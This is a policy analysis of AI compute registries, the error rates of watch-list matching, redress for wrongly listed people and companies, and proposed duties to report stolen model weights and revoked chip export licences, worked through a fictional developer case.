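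Many users need only to look up particular entries in the registry. A second-hand dealer who is offered 200 chips could enter their serial numbers and learn whether anyone has reported them stolen or barred their resale, without seeing who owns them. The system could record each search, limit the number of searches per account, and alert staff if someone tries to copy the database. If every agency instead received a full copy, thieves could steal all the data by breaking into the least secure agency.

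Huizenga's text would protect Commerce's record with the same confidentiality rules as export licence files, but those rules wouldn't prevent hacking. It would require Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity only when it later considers more advanced mechanisms. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already raises this problem because it collects data from all its users' chips in Nvidia's own cloud service. This gives hackers a single target and leaves the evidence with a company that has a commercial interest in what it shows.

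Access limits can also keep out people who need the information. An FBI agent looking for stolen weights on a Sunday night can't wait for the owner of each database to return to work. A few officials on duty around the clock could have the power to open a full entry in an emergency, provided they write down the reason and someone from another agency reviews it the next day.

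## How often would a match be wrong, and what can a wrongly listed party do?

A compute registry would give officials and sellers many more names to compare with the watch-lists, and each comparison can go wrong in two ways. A clerk may mistake an innocent customer for someone on the list, or may correctly match a customer who should never have been listed or should have been removed years ago. Better software helps a customer who shares a suspect's name, but a customer who shouldn't be on the list needs an official to reconsider the listing.

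### Matching people

Screening software usually starts with the name. It removes titles and accents, puts family and given names in a standard order, converts other scripts into Latin letters, and scores the result against each name on the list. Software that accepts only identical spellings misses a man whose name is spelled Mohammed in his passport and Muhamad on the list, but accepting close spellings also flags unrelated people with similar names.

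Common names cause matching errors even when spelled correctly. Roughly 300,000 people in China are named Zhang Wei, written with the same two characters. In Latin letters, other people whose names use different characters are also Zhang Wei. Someone from Hong Kong with the same characters would probably spell the name Cheung Wai. Adding a date of birth may not identify one person. If the births of the 300,000 were spread evenly over 60 years, about 14 of them would share any given date of birth. Clerks also swap the day and the month, and some countries enter 1 January for people who don't know their birthday.

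A passport number usually settles whether a match is correct, as long as the list has the current one. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) suggests that it often didn't. FBI agents are supposed to update a suspect's entry when they find new identifying details. Auditors found 12 cases in which agents had discovered a new government-issued identifier, and in 8 of them the agent had not sent it on. The sample is tiny, but the explanation is believable. Many agents did not realise that the list fed other agencies' databases, so they didn't see how a new passport number could help a border officer.

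Suspects also use several identities. At the end of 2008 the list held more than 1.1 million identities, which officials estimated belonged to about 400,000 people. Each extra alias makes a screener more likely to find the suspect, but also more likely to stop somebody else.

### Matching companies

Companies can't be identified by fingerprints, as people can, and their owners can cheaply create new ones. The closest thing a company has to a passport number is its number in the national company register. It keeps that number when it changes its name, but a new subsidiary gets its own. Traditionally, a legally separate subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could go on buying American goods unless BIS listed it too. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some listed companies formed affiliates for this purpose.

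In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50% Rule, to close this gap. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own half or more. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that exporters must add the stakes of different listed owners together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent are enough. They must also trace ownership through intermediate companies. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of Northlake's Malaysian subsidiary, the subsidiary is covered, although the listed company's effective share is only 25 per cent. If the listed company instead owned 49 per cent of a holding company that owned the whole subsidiary, the rule would not apply, though its effective share would be almost twice as large.

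Automatic coverage depends on ownership rather than control, so a company is not automatically covered if a listed party appoints most of its directors but holds only 40 per cent of its shares. When listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). This is a reasonable way to stop exporters from choosing not to check ownership, but it is hard on an honest company in a country with poor ownership records, because the company may be unable to prove that a listed shareholder's stake is small.

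None of this applies at the moment. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its limits on rare earth exports. When the two governments extended the truce, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS has neither withdrawn nor changed the rule, so it will return unless BIS acts again. With the rule suspended, Commerce had to name the affiliates it wanted to restrict when it listed Megaspeed in November.

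If the rule returns, checking a customer's name against the government's screening list will no longer be enough, because the list won't include the affiliates. Each exporter will have to work out who owns the customer, and two exporters could reach different answers about the same company.

Ownership already matters for rented computing power under the November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule's threshold is access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns or controls its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

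### 519 matches for 19 listed customers

Even a check that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false matches. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are on a watch-list. Its name-matching software catches 95 per cent of the listed customers but also flags 0.5 per cent of the others. It would therefore flag 19 listed customers and about 500 unlisted ones. These rates are invented, but similar rates would also produce mostly false matches.

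- Listed customers flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Other customers flagged: 99,980 × 0.005 ≈ 500
- Share of matches that are right: 19 ÷ 519 ≈ 3.7 per cent

The software wrongly flags only one innocent customer in 200, yet more than 96 per cent of its matches are false, because innocent customers outnumber listed ones by about 5,000 to one. If the company also requires a second identifier to match, such as a date of birth or a company registration number, the software wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of innocent customers. However, the share of listed customers it catches falls to 90 per cent, because some entries on the list lack that identifier or have an outdated one.

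| | Name only | Name and second identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Listed customers caught | 19 | 18 |
| Listed customers missed | 1 | 2 |
| Innocent customers flagged | about 500 | about 10 |
| Share of matches that are right | under 4 per cent | about 64 per cent |
| Staff time, at two hours a match | about 1,040 hours | about 56 hours |

The second identifier spares about 490 innocent customers and saves six months (1,040 hours) of one employee's work, but it misses one more listed customer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a match leads to and who the missed customer is. Five hundred false matches are a nuisance if each only prompts an employee to look at a file, but if a match closes the account, 500 companies lose access to their own data. If the additional missed customer is a military laboratory renting thousands of chips, however, most security officials would gladly spend the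 1,040 hours to catch it.

A company could use both checks, holding orders from the 28 customers who match on both points and letting the other 491 continue while staff review them. If the second check catches 18 of the same 19 customers, only one of those 491 is really on the list. Reviewers tired from hundreds of false alarms might well miss that customer.

Checking fewer customers reduces false matches more than better software does. If all 20 listed customers were among the cloud company's 500 largest, checking only those 500 by name would produce 19 correct matches and two or three false ones. This strongly favors limiting checks to customers who rent a lot of computing power, though a listed customer could then avoid the check by dividing its work among small accounts.

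A company that checks its customers against the list every night will flag the same innocent people each time unless it records whom it has cleared. To prevent such repeat matches, the US government gives travellers a redress number that they can add to a booking, so that the airline's check can distinguish them from a suspect with the same name.

### What auditors found on the terrorist watch-list

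The arithmetic so far assumes that the right people are on the list. The 2009 audit tested this assumption for the FBI's part of the terrorist watch-list. Auditors compared the list with the case files of 216 terrorism investigations that the Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis field offices had opened or closed between October 2005 and March 2008.

| Failure | Cases checked | Rate |
|---|---|---|
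| Suspect not nominated, against FBI policy | 216 opened or closed | 15 per cent |
| Suspect nominated late | 95 opened | 78 per cent, taking 42 days on average |
| Suspect removed late | 85 closed | 72 per cent, taking 60 days on average |
| Suspect not removed, against FBI policy | 85 closed | 8 per cent |

Some agents on domestic cases didn't know they had to nominate anyone, and one admitted he had forgotten the paperwork. Headquarters units caused more of the delays than field offices did. Of the 74 late nominations, 34 were late only because of headquarters, 11 only because of field offices and 29 because of both. Before the late entries appeared, nine people whose names matched those of the suspects tried to cross the border.

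Late removals also harmed people. Screeners encountered nine people a total of 13 times after their names should have come off the list, and at least six of the encounters delayed their travel. In at least one case, screeners mistook somebody else for a former suspect whose entry should already have been removed.

The auditors also looked beyond the three field offices, which are not a national sample, to all 68,669 identities on the list that came from the FBI. About 35 per cent, or 24,000, were linked to cases without a current terrorism classification. Not all of these entries were necessarily wrong, since some people may stay on the list after a case closes. In a sample of these entries, though, the auditors found many people who belonged on the list at first but should have come off when their case ended. One had stayed on for nearly five years. Other names had come straight from the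 FBI's fingerprint division, often with little or no information about a link to terrorism, and the division had no formal process for removing them.

A follow-up audit in 2014 found that the FBI had improved at adding names, and Courthouse News reports that no investigation subjects were missing from the list. Removal was still slow. For people who were not under investigation, the FBI typically took 44 business days to add a name and about 78 days to remove one after deciding that the person was no longer a threat. The auditors blamed redundant procedures at headquarters. An agency has a reason to fix missing names first, because a missing name can lead to an attack and a public inquiry, while keeping a name on the list too long mostly inconveniences the listed person, who may never be told the reason.

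The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the whole system in a January 2025 report. It counted about 6,000 Americans on the list, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The board also recommended ways to make the lists more reliable, but it cannot effectively press for them because the administration removed all but one of its members in 2025, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports.

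### What a listed traveller can do

A traveller who keeps having trouble at airports can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP). Most people who apply share a name or some other detail with a suspect, and the programme can clear up the confusion. For a long time it did much less for people who really were on the list, because officials would neither confirm nor deny the listing and applicants had to guess which accusation to answer.

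In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen people on the No Fly List challenged the government's process for contesting a listing. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, Anna Brown, ruled that it violated their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. The government had not told them why they were barred from flying or given them a meaningful chance to respond. That October it told seven of the thirteen that they were free to fly. It changed the process the following year, and in 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the new version.

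The Fourth Circuit's *Long v. Bondi* (2025) sets out how it now works for US citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has refused to board:

1. The traveller applies, and officials review the listing.
2. If it stands, a letter confirms that the traveller is on the No Fly List.
3. On request, a second letter states which criterion applies and, where secrecy allows, summarises the unclassified evidence.
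4. The traveller can reply and send evidence.
5. The Threat Screening Center makes a recommendation, and the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) decides. The traveller can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

Saadiq Long's case shows how far this falls short. Long, an American who had served in the Air Force for almost eleven years, learned in 2012 that he could not board a flight to visit his sick mother. He applied to TRIP, sued in 2015 and applied again. The letters he eventually received cited training he had taken part in and an arrest in Turkey near the Syrian border. In April 2019, the TSA decided that he belonged on the list. The Threat Screening Center later removed him, based on "currently available information".

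Long remained on the wider watch-list, and he cannot get an answer about that list through the five steps. By then he was a truck driver in Oklahoma. He alleges that local police stopped him five times in about three months because of the flag. The TSA preliminarily refused him two credentials he needed for some of his work, under a rule that lets it consult terrorist watch-lists. In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that he could challenge his place on the watch-list in court because of these refusals, but it did not decide whether the government had been right to list him.

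It also let him continue his case about the No Fly List, because of the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *FBI v. Fikre*. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who had emigrated from Sudan, alleged that FBI agents had offered to help get him off the list if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused and sued. In 2016 the government removed him from the list and argued that this ended the case. All nine justices disagreed. The government had promised not to list him again based on the information it then had, but it had not shown that it wouldn't list him for doing the same things in future. If removal alone ended a case, an agency could avoid a judgment on any listing by withdrawing it just before the court ruled. The justices did not decide whether Fikre's allegations were true.

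### What a listed company can do

The most useful precedent for companies is the case of Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners. Ralls bought four US companies to build wind farms in Oregon near a naval site, and President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that he had taken Ralls' property without due process. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government handed over 3,487 pages that November. The amount suggests that secrecy was not the only reason the government had told Ralls so little.

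The ruling drew on earlier cases about organisations that the State Department had designated as terrorist. It does not give companies access to classified evidence, so a company may see thousands of pages without finding the fact that decided its case. It also helps only parties whom the Constitution protects. Most of the chip buyers that BIS lists are foreign, and courts generally do not extend that protection to foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States.

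A company on the Entity List can write to the interagency committee that runs the list and ask to be removed. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. Alibaba, which calls the listing of its subsidiary Apex a mistake, would have to persuade every department with a vote. A listed company cannot appeal within the Commerce Department. It also can't bring the ordinary kind of lawsuit against an agency, because the export control law exempts these decisions from the statute that allows such suits. That leaves mainly constitutional claims.

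In November 2025 BIS removed several entries for China from the list, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025). BIS published the decision in the same week that it suspended the rule under an agreement with China, so the removals are weak evidence that the committee readily corrects its own errors.

Companies have done better against the Pentagon's list. In March 2021 a federal judge blocked the designation of the phone maker Xiaomi after finding the evidence thin. The evidence was largely the company's investments in 5G and AI and an award to its founder. The Pentagon dropped the designation two months later. Xiaomi could sue because the government had published the listing and had to produce its reasons in court.

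### Notice before, after or never

What a wrongly listed party can do depends mostly on when it finds out.

| Notice | Example | What the party can do | What the government risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | The chance to respond that the court gave Ralls | Correct a mistake before it does harm | The party moves chips, money or records first |
| Afterwards, with reasons | Americans refused boarding | Answer the reasons and ask for a new decision | Revealing what investigators know |
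| Afterwards, by publication | Entity List | Ask for removal | The owners start again under a new name |
| Never | Most of the terrorist watch-list; BIS's warning letters to sellers | Guess | Nobody reports the errors |

Courts don't agree on how early notice must come, as the two rulings on Anthropic show.

Security agencies object that notifying listed parties warns suspects. They also fear that a group could use a redress scheme to test the list by having ten members apply and then sending whichever one officials clear. A chip buyer could do the same with ten shell companies. Even a vague reason for a listing can expose a source if only three people knew the fact behind it. In Fikre's case, the government also argued that letting such lawsuits continue could force it to disclose classified information, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly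 List case*. The Supreme Court let the case continue, though two justices wrote separately that the government need not disclose secrets to get such a case dismissed.

Fear of warning suspects is a poor reason to stay silent after a refusal, because a man turned away at the gate or a company whose chip order has stalled for months already suspects something. The fear that groups will test the list is harder to answer, because any honest scheme has to tell some people that they are clear. Officials can make testing harder by requiring applicants to prove who they are and who owns them, and by answering only those who have been refused. Britain and Canada protect sources by letting a security-cleared lawyer see the secret evidence and argue for the listed person. The lawyer generally can't discuss that evidence with the listed person, so the judge may never hear an innocent explanation that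 only that person knows.

### What an AI watch-list could copy

A watch-list for compute customers could handle a match as a gun background check does, by delaying the sale while someone confirms the buyer's identity. The seller could hold a large order for a few business days and refuse it only if a second identifier also matched. The agency would need a deadline for its decision, because otherwise a backlog could leave orders on hold indefinitely, which would amount to refusing them.

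The Threat Screening Center reviews its entries for US citizens and permanent residents twice a year. Everyone on an AI list should get the same review, and an entry should lapse unless the agency that made it confirms that the reason still holds. Some valid flags would lapse through neglect, though reminding the agency a month ahead could reduce that risk. The 2009 audit suggests that without an expiry date, thousands of old entries would remain.

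Redress should cover the flag and every decision based on it. Long was allowed to fly again but was still refused work credentials, because the programme corrected only one use of the listing. A cloud company that closes Northlake's account because of a government flag should have to say so, unless an investigator has obtained a temporary gag order. Northlake should then get an unclassified summary, and someone who did not make the flag should decide its case within a set number of days. The rules for TRIP require only a "timely" answer.

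Foreign companies are the hardest to protect. The No Fly List's redress process gives reasons only to Americans and permanent residents, and Ralls won its case because it had property in the United States. If Congress copied those limits, the remedy would not cover most of the companies that an AI watch-list would probably name. Congress could instead give all listed companies, including foreign ones, a right to reasons and review in the law that created the list. Security officials would resist, since a Chinese military supplier would have the same right as an honest data centre in Johor. But the supplier would get only an unclassified summary of the reasons, and sellers would still refuse to sell to it during the review.

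Someone outside the listing agency also needs access to the files. Auditors pulled 85 closed cases in three cities and found that late removals from the FBI's list were common. The people wrongly listed could not have found this out, and the agents responsible did not count late removals.

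## How should duties to notify be assigned?

In most of the failures described so far, somebody had the warning. The Air Force had the gunman's fingerprints, OpenAI had written up the Medicare breach, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. A workable duty to notify therefore has to specify who receives the warning, by when, what it must contain at minimum, who confirms receipt, and which body must then act.

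### Six events and a joint desk

The duties below assume that Congress creates a joint desk, an office staffed around the clock by BIS, the FBI, the NSA, CISA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The desk would copy the arrangement the terrorist watch-list centre adopted for revoked visas in 2004. CISA would be a reasonable host, because CIRCIA will already require it to pass on cyber reports. It also doesn't decide on chip licences or listings, so a notice is unlikely to embarrass it. However, its slow progress on the CIRCIA rule counts against it.

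The last column shows what comes from an existing law or bill. Everything else is a new proposal.

| Event | Who must tell whom, and by when | Minimum content | Who acknowledges | Who must act | What is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New registration | Large developers tell the registry before operating a frontier model; owners of 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, within 30 days of reaching that number | Business names, offices, main owners, three contacts; company number; chips and sites | Registry, in 5 business days | Registry compares owners with the Entity List and other lists | Developers' duty and the first four items: New York law, FRONTIER Act |
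| Change of owner | Developer or chip owner tells the registry by the day of the change | Old and new owners, their shares, company numbers | Registry, in 2 business days | Registry checks the new owners; BIS reviews any licences | Developers' deadline: FRONTIER Act |
| Transfer of compute | Seller and buyer, or cloud company and large tenant, each tell the registry within 7 days | Chip identifiers, number, sites, new operator | Registry, in 1 business day | BIS investigates if the two reports differ | Nothing |
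| Theft of weights | Developer tells the joint desk briefly within 24 hours and more fully within 72 | What happened, when the developer found out, suspected thief and method, danger to the public | Duty officer, in 4 hours | FBI looks for the thief; CISA warns other developers and cloud companies | 72 hours: FRONTIER Act; content: AI Incident Reporting Act |
| Revoked licence | BIS tells the desk, the registry, and affected cloud companies and states within 24 hours | Legal name and company number, date, legal ground, whether the holder can still contest it | Each recipient, in 1 business day | Each recipient records its own decision in 10 business days | 24 hours: CIRCIA, for cyber reports |
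| Terrorism-related lead | Company tells the FBI within 24 hours of finding a credible threat to life; agencies report any such lead within 3 days | Identifying details, what someone saw, how reliable it is, the word "unproven" | FBI, in 24 hours | FBI opens a case, nominates the person for the watch-list or closes the lead within 90 days | 24 hours: New York law, for incidents involving frontier models |

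The threshold of 10,000 chips applies to the total across all of an owner's sites. On the assumptions used earlier, that many H100s would take about nine and a half months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A lower threshold would catch slower runs, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

The duty to report theft fills a large gap in state law. Like California's statute, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) covers stolen weights only if someone is hurt. A notice within 24 hours need only include a phone number and a statement that someone has probably copied a certain model.

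Employees and members of the public should be able to use the desk too. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let anyone report a critical safety incident confidentially, but it would not require officials to review reports from anyone other than developers.

All the agencies should work from the same written instructions. GAO reports that after the visa review, the State Department said it was combining every agency's procedures into one flowchart, so that each agency would have a written description of what the others were doing. Homeland Security also began entering revocations into a database that tracked each case's status.

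### Why every notice needs an answer

Take a report of stolen weights that has to pass through five hand-offs. An engineer tells the developer's lawyers, who tell the joint desk. The desk tells FBI headquarters, headquarters tells a field office, and the field office tells a cloud company where the thief may have stored the copy. If each hand-off succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the share of notices that reach the cloud company is:

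0.95^5 ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent

Now suppose that each recipient must acknowledge the notice, and that a sender who gets no acknowledgement tries once more. A hand-off then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of the time:

0.9975^5 ≈ 0.988, or about 99 per cent

Both results assume that failures are independent, so that a problem at one hand-off doesn't make a problem at the next more likely, and a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Real failures are often linked. If nobody reads a mailbox, a second email to it will fail too. If a retry fixed only half of the failed hand-offs, each hand-off would succeed 97.5 per cent of the time and only 88 per cent of notices would get through. The second attempt should therefore go by another route, such as a phone call to a named deputy. An automatic reply shouldn't count as an acknowledgement,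 because it shows only that a machine received the message.

Even 95 per cent may be optimistic. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* examined 1,654 radiology reports on patients whom an Australian emergency department had sent home. Before the hospital introduced an electronic system, staff had documented an acknowledgement for 70.6 per cent. At that rate, five hand-offs would deliver 18 per cent of notices, or 64 per cent if each hand-off allowed one retry. Doctors may have read some of the other reports without recording it, so the share they read was probably higher. But a sender can't tell whether an unacknowledged report has been read.

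### Must officials share, or may they?

New York's law lets the recipient of an incident report decide whether to share it. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the state's new AI office "may transmit" a report to other governments after weighing matters such as the incident's severity and the need for coordination. The office must also consider sending the report to the state attorney general, but an auditor would struggle to check that it had, because an official can consider this without writing anything down.

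A better rule would require the recipient to send the notice to the bodies in the table unless a named official records a reason for withholding it. The reason should expire after 30 days unless a more senior official renews it. Prosecutors could still protect an investigation. In the Megaspeed case, this rule would have made someone at the Justice Department defend the pause every month instead of requesting it once.

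Companies should also be required to notify the government, at least about theft and threats to life. In June 2026 Senator Warner told Treasury Secretary Bessent that a purely voluntary regime for AI and cybersecurity would put banks and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the president's order struck a good balance between innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Voluntary cooperation can work well when a company wants the government's help, but it works badly when the news could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit, as news of a stolen model might.

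Companies should remain free to decide whether to report users who worry them but have not threatened anyone's life. The proposed duty covers only credible threats, so a company wouldn't have to report every violent story or angry remark. The threat need not be imminent, because the imminence test failed at Tumbler Ridge.

### One index and one form

Congress could put all the evidence in a central database or create an index that shows which agency holds each file. An index entry for Northlake Analytics would contain its legal name and company number, the type of flag, the date, the expiry date and a contact at BIS. An FBI agent who wanted the evidence would call that contact.

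The index is the better choice for most flags. Someone who broke into it would still learn which companies the government suspected, but not the reasons or the sources. BIS could also correct its own file without relying on five other agencies to update their copies. The drawback is that an index is useful only if the agency holding the file answers calls about it, so the joint desk would need authority to escalate unanswered ones.

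Reports could likewise go to one office or to several. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes how developers will face different deadlines in New York and California from January 2027, while a new Illinois law adds independent audits. A single federal office would be simpler, but if a report got stuck there, no other office would have it.

New York has a provision that could combine the advantages of both. If its AI office approves a federal reporting rule as at least substantially equivalent to its own, a developer can follow the federal rule and send New York a copy at the same time. Other states could do the same. A developer would then fill in one form and send it directly to every office entitled to receive it. The state offices could also notice if the federal office did nothing. New York currently has no federal rule for AI incidents that it could approve.

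### What to publish

The names of registered developers should be public, as they will be in New York, because customers and rivals can then notice if a developer is missing. Incident reports should start out confidential. New York exempts them from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2028. If a model is stolen, a yearly summary would come too late to help other companies with the same weakness. CISA should send those companies a technical warning within days, without naming the victim.

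Information about compute is harder to make public, since a list of chips by address would help saboteurs. But much of it may become public anyway. Another of Warner's bills, the Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, would require every data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to disclose its electricity and water use, and two federal agencies would publish the results each year. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 25 megawatts can power about 18,000 of them, enough for a 10^26-operation training run in a little over five months. Registry staff could use the figures to look for large unregistered sites, although many would turn out to do ordinary computing.

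Under the same bill, knowing failures to comply could bring penalties of $100,000 a day. But King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that the draft names no federal regulator to collect those penalties if a state chooses not to, so the duty could have no enforcer in that state.

### Protection for prompt reporters, penalties for late ones

The AI Incident Reporting Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar the use of a report against the developer that filed it, but does not expressly limit this protection to reports filed on time. Protecting only developers that meet the deadline would be better. A developer that had a bad incident on Monday would then have a strong reason to send the first notice by Tuesday, before its lawyers had finished their work.

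In September, Bessent told a House committee that labs should remain liable for what they build and that lawmakers should not give them "a blank check", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. This is a good argument against excusing companies from liability for harm, but a weaker one against barring the use of a company's notice against it, because victims could still sue and regulators could still use the company's logs, its employees' testimony and anything they found themselves.

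Australia has also not settled what limits to place on officials' use of reports. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government's announcement of the new duties did not address such limits.

Penalties need to cover every company that has a duty to notify. New York requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its penalties for not reporting, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to "large" developers, according to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. A young laboratory with a powerful model and $100 million in revenue would have to report but would not face those fines. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap because any frontier developer that broke its reporting rules could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

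Fines make less sense for agencies, because one part of the government would be paying another. Even large court settlements usually come from a general Treasury fund rather than the budget of the agency at fault. Publishing each agency's late notices would be cheaper, and Congress could withhold bonuses from political appointees, as it did after the Texas church shooting. Officials should face discipline for hiding a notice or falsely certifying that they sent one, but not for an honest mistake, because punishing mistakes would give them the same reason as companies to keep quiet.

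### A revoked licence, followed through

Calder Ridge is a fictional AI developer with $600 million in revenue and one model above the 10^26 threshold. It owns 6,000 H100s in Ohio and rents 10,000 from a cloud company in Virginia. The cloud company has registered Calder Ridge as a verified customer. Calder Ridge also has a BIS licence to send 5,000 chips to its data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In December 2026 it files its disclosure statement in New York.

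On Monday, 1 March 2027, BIS inspectors find 800 chips missing in Johor, and BIS revokes the licence. Here is what could happen under the laws now in force or about to take effect:

- The cloud company hears nothing. A revoked licence is not an Entity List entry, so the nightly check of customers' names finds no match. Calder Ridge remains a verified customer.
- New York hears nothing either. The statement covers names, offices, owners and contacts, none of which have changed. Under the law on the New York State Senate's website, it normally needs renewal only every two years, so it could stay current until December 2028.
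- Calder Ridge keeps training. On the earlier assumptions, its 16,000 American chips could complete another 10^26-operation run by the end of August.
- In May an investment fund buys 12 per cent of the company. Calder Ridge tells New York, because its list of main owners has changed. The fund belongs to a businessman whom BIS suspects of receiving the missing chips, but BIS doesn't know about the purchase and New York doesn't know about the suspicion.

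Nobody has broken a duty to notify. The New York statute lets the state's AI office share incident reports and risk summaries but does not mention ownership filings. BIS has no deadline for telling anyone about the revocation.

Under the duties in the table, BIS would send its notice by 2 March. The joint desk, the registry, the cloud company and New York would acknowledge it by 3 March. Each would then have ten business days to record a decision. The cloud company might refuse to rent Calder Ridge more chips but leave its existing work running. New York would probably keep the filing open, since a disclosure statement is not a permission and closing it would leave the state with less information. When the fund bought its stake, the federal registry would receive the new owner's name by the day of the purchase, and BIS would review the remaining licences.

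Suppose instead that on 12 March Calder Ridge proves the 800 chips were at a repair depot in Penang. BIS restores the licence and sends a correction to everyone who acknowledged the first notice. The cloud company lifts its freeze after less than two weeks. If the revocation had automatically closed Calder Ridge's account and state filing, the company would have lost a training run because of a missing repair slip.

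The confidentiality rule for licence files generally prevents BIS from warning the cloud company, so Congress would have to change the law to allow that warning. The new law should let BIS disclose the revocation and its legal ground but not the rest of the file.

### Too many notices, too much power

Industry groups complained that CIRCIA's draft rule was too broad, and duties to notify about AI developers and compute holders could be too broad as well. Research in health care supports their concern. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports on six focus groups with 44 staff at two US Veterans Affairs facilities. Doctors said they received large numbers of alerts and thought many were unnecessary. Electronic records don't always help. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms*, a review of earlier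 research, describes one study in which the odds of poor follow-up were more than twice as high with a certain kind of electronic record as with none. The review also found that doctors were sometimes unsure who was responsible for following up, which is a good reason to name one body that must act on each notification.

Most of the six events would not overwhelm the recipients with notices. Thefts of frontier models and revoked chip licences should be rare enough for a person to read every notice. Transfers of compute could run to many thousands a year, but software can compare the seller's report with the buyer's and show staff only the differences. The main problem is the volume of leads about dangerous users. If one company sent the FBI 5,000 a year and each took two hours to review, the FBI would need about five full-time employees for that company alone. That is affordable, but if the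 FBI didn't hire them, the leads would pile up unread, as the driving notices did in Massachusetts.

Some companies may also respond to a strict duty by looking less hard for problems, since they can't report what they haven't found. Protecting companies that report promptly reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it. The law should also require large developers to monitor their own agents and keep logs, so that an auditor can check what they should have noticed.

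Political misuse is the most serious objection. The flag on Anthropic spread quickly, and a faster system would also spread unfair flags faster. Semafor reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute fears the administration's private arrangements for reviewing models will be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's moves against their models in June excessive for the safety issues involved. A government that decides which companies carry a warning and which customers may use a model can also end up choosing which companies succeed, a complaint Sam Altman made about the approved list of customers.

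The content rules offer some protection. Each revocation notice would have to cite a signed decision and its legal ground, so a social media post would not be enough. Recipients would decide for themselves what to do, and a flag would lapse unless someone renewed it. No filing system can stop a president from publicly ordering agencies to drop a supplier, but in a later lawsuit the record would show whether anyone had made a legal decision before the agencies acted.

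### Could the industry run it?

Several companies and officials prefer a self-regulator, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it. Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. Senator Dave McCormick also supports the idea, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

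*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to follow the body's rules, whether or not it wanted to join. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA by 12 to 10. A government supervisor could order the body to write a rule by a certain date and impose its own if the result was inadequate. A charge on compute providers would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding. Safety officers from the companies would form a committee that could report emerging risks directly to the board.

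This has advantages for notification. The body could pay technical staff about $1 million a year, which Thomas gives as the going rate for good AI engineers. No government agency can match that salary. With an exemption from competition law, the body could also pass a warning from one developer to its rivals, which Nvidia could not do with its private no-sell list.

If developers reported only to the self-regulator, which then told the government, the chain would have six hand-offs instead of five. If each hand-off succeeded 95 per cent of the time, 74 per cent of notices would arrive instead of 77. The self-regulator also couldn't search a thief's house or revoke an export licence, and most chip sellers and data-centre owners would not be members. It could write the common form and define the incidents to be reported, but developers should send the form to the government at the same time.

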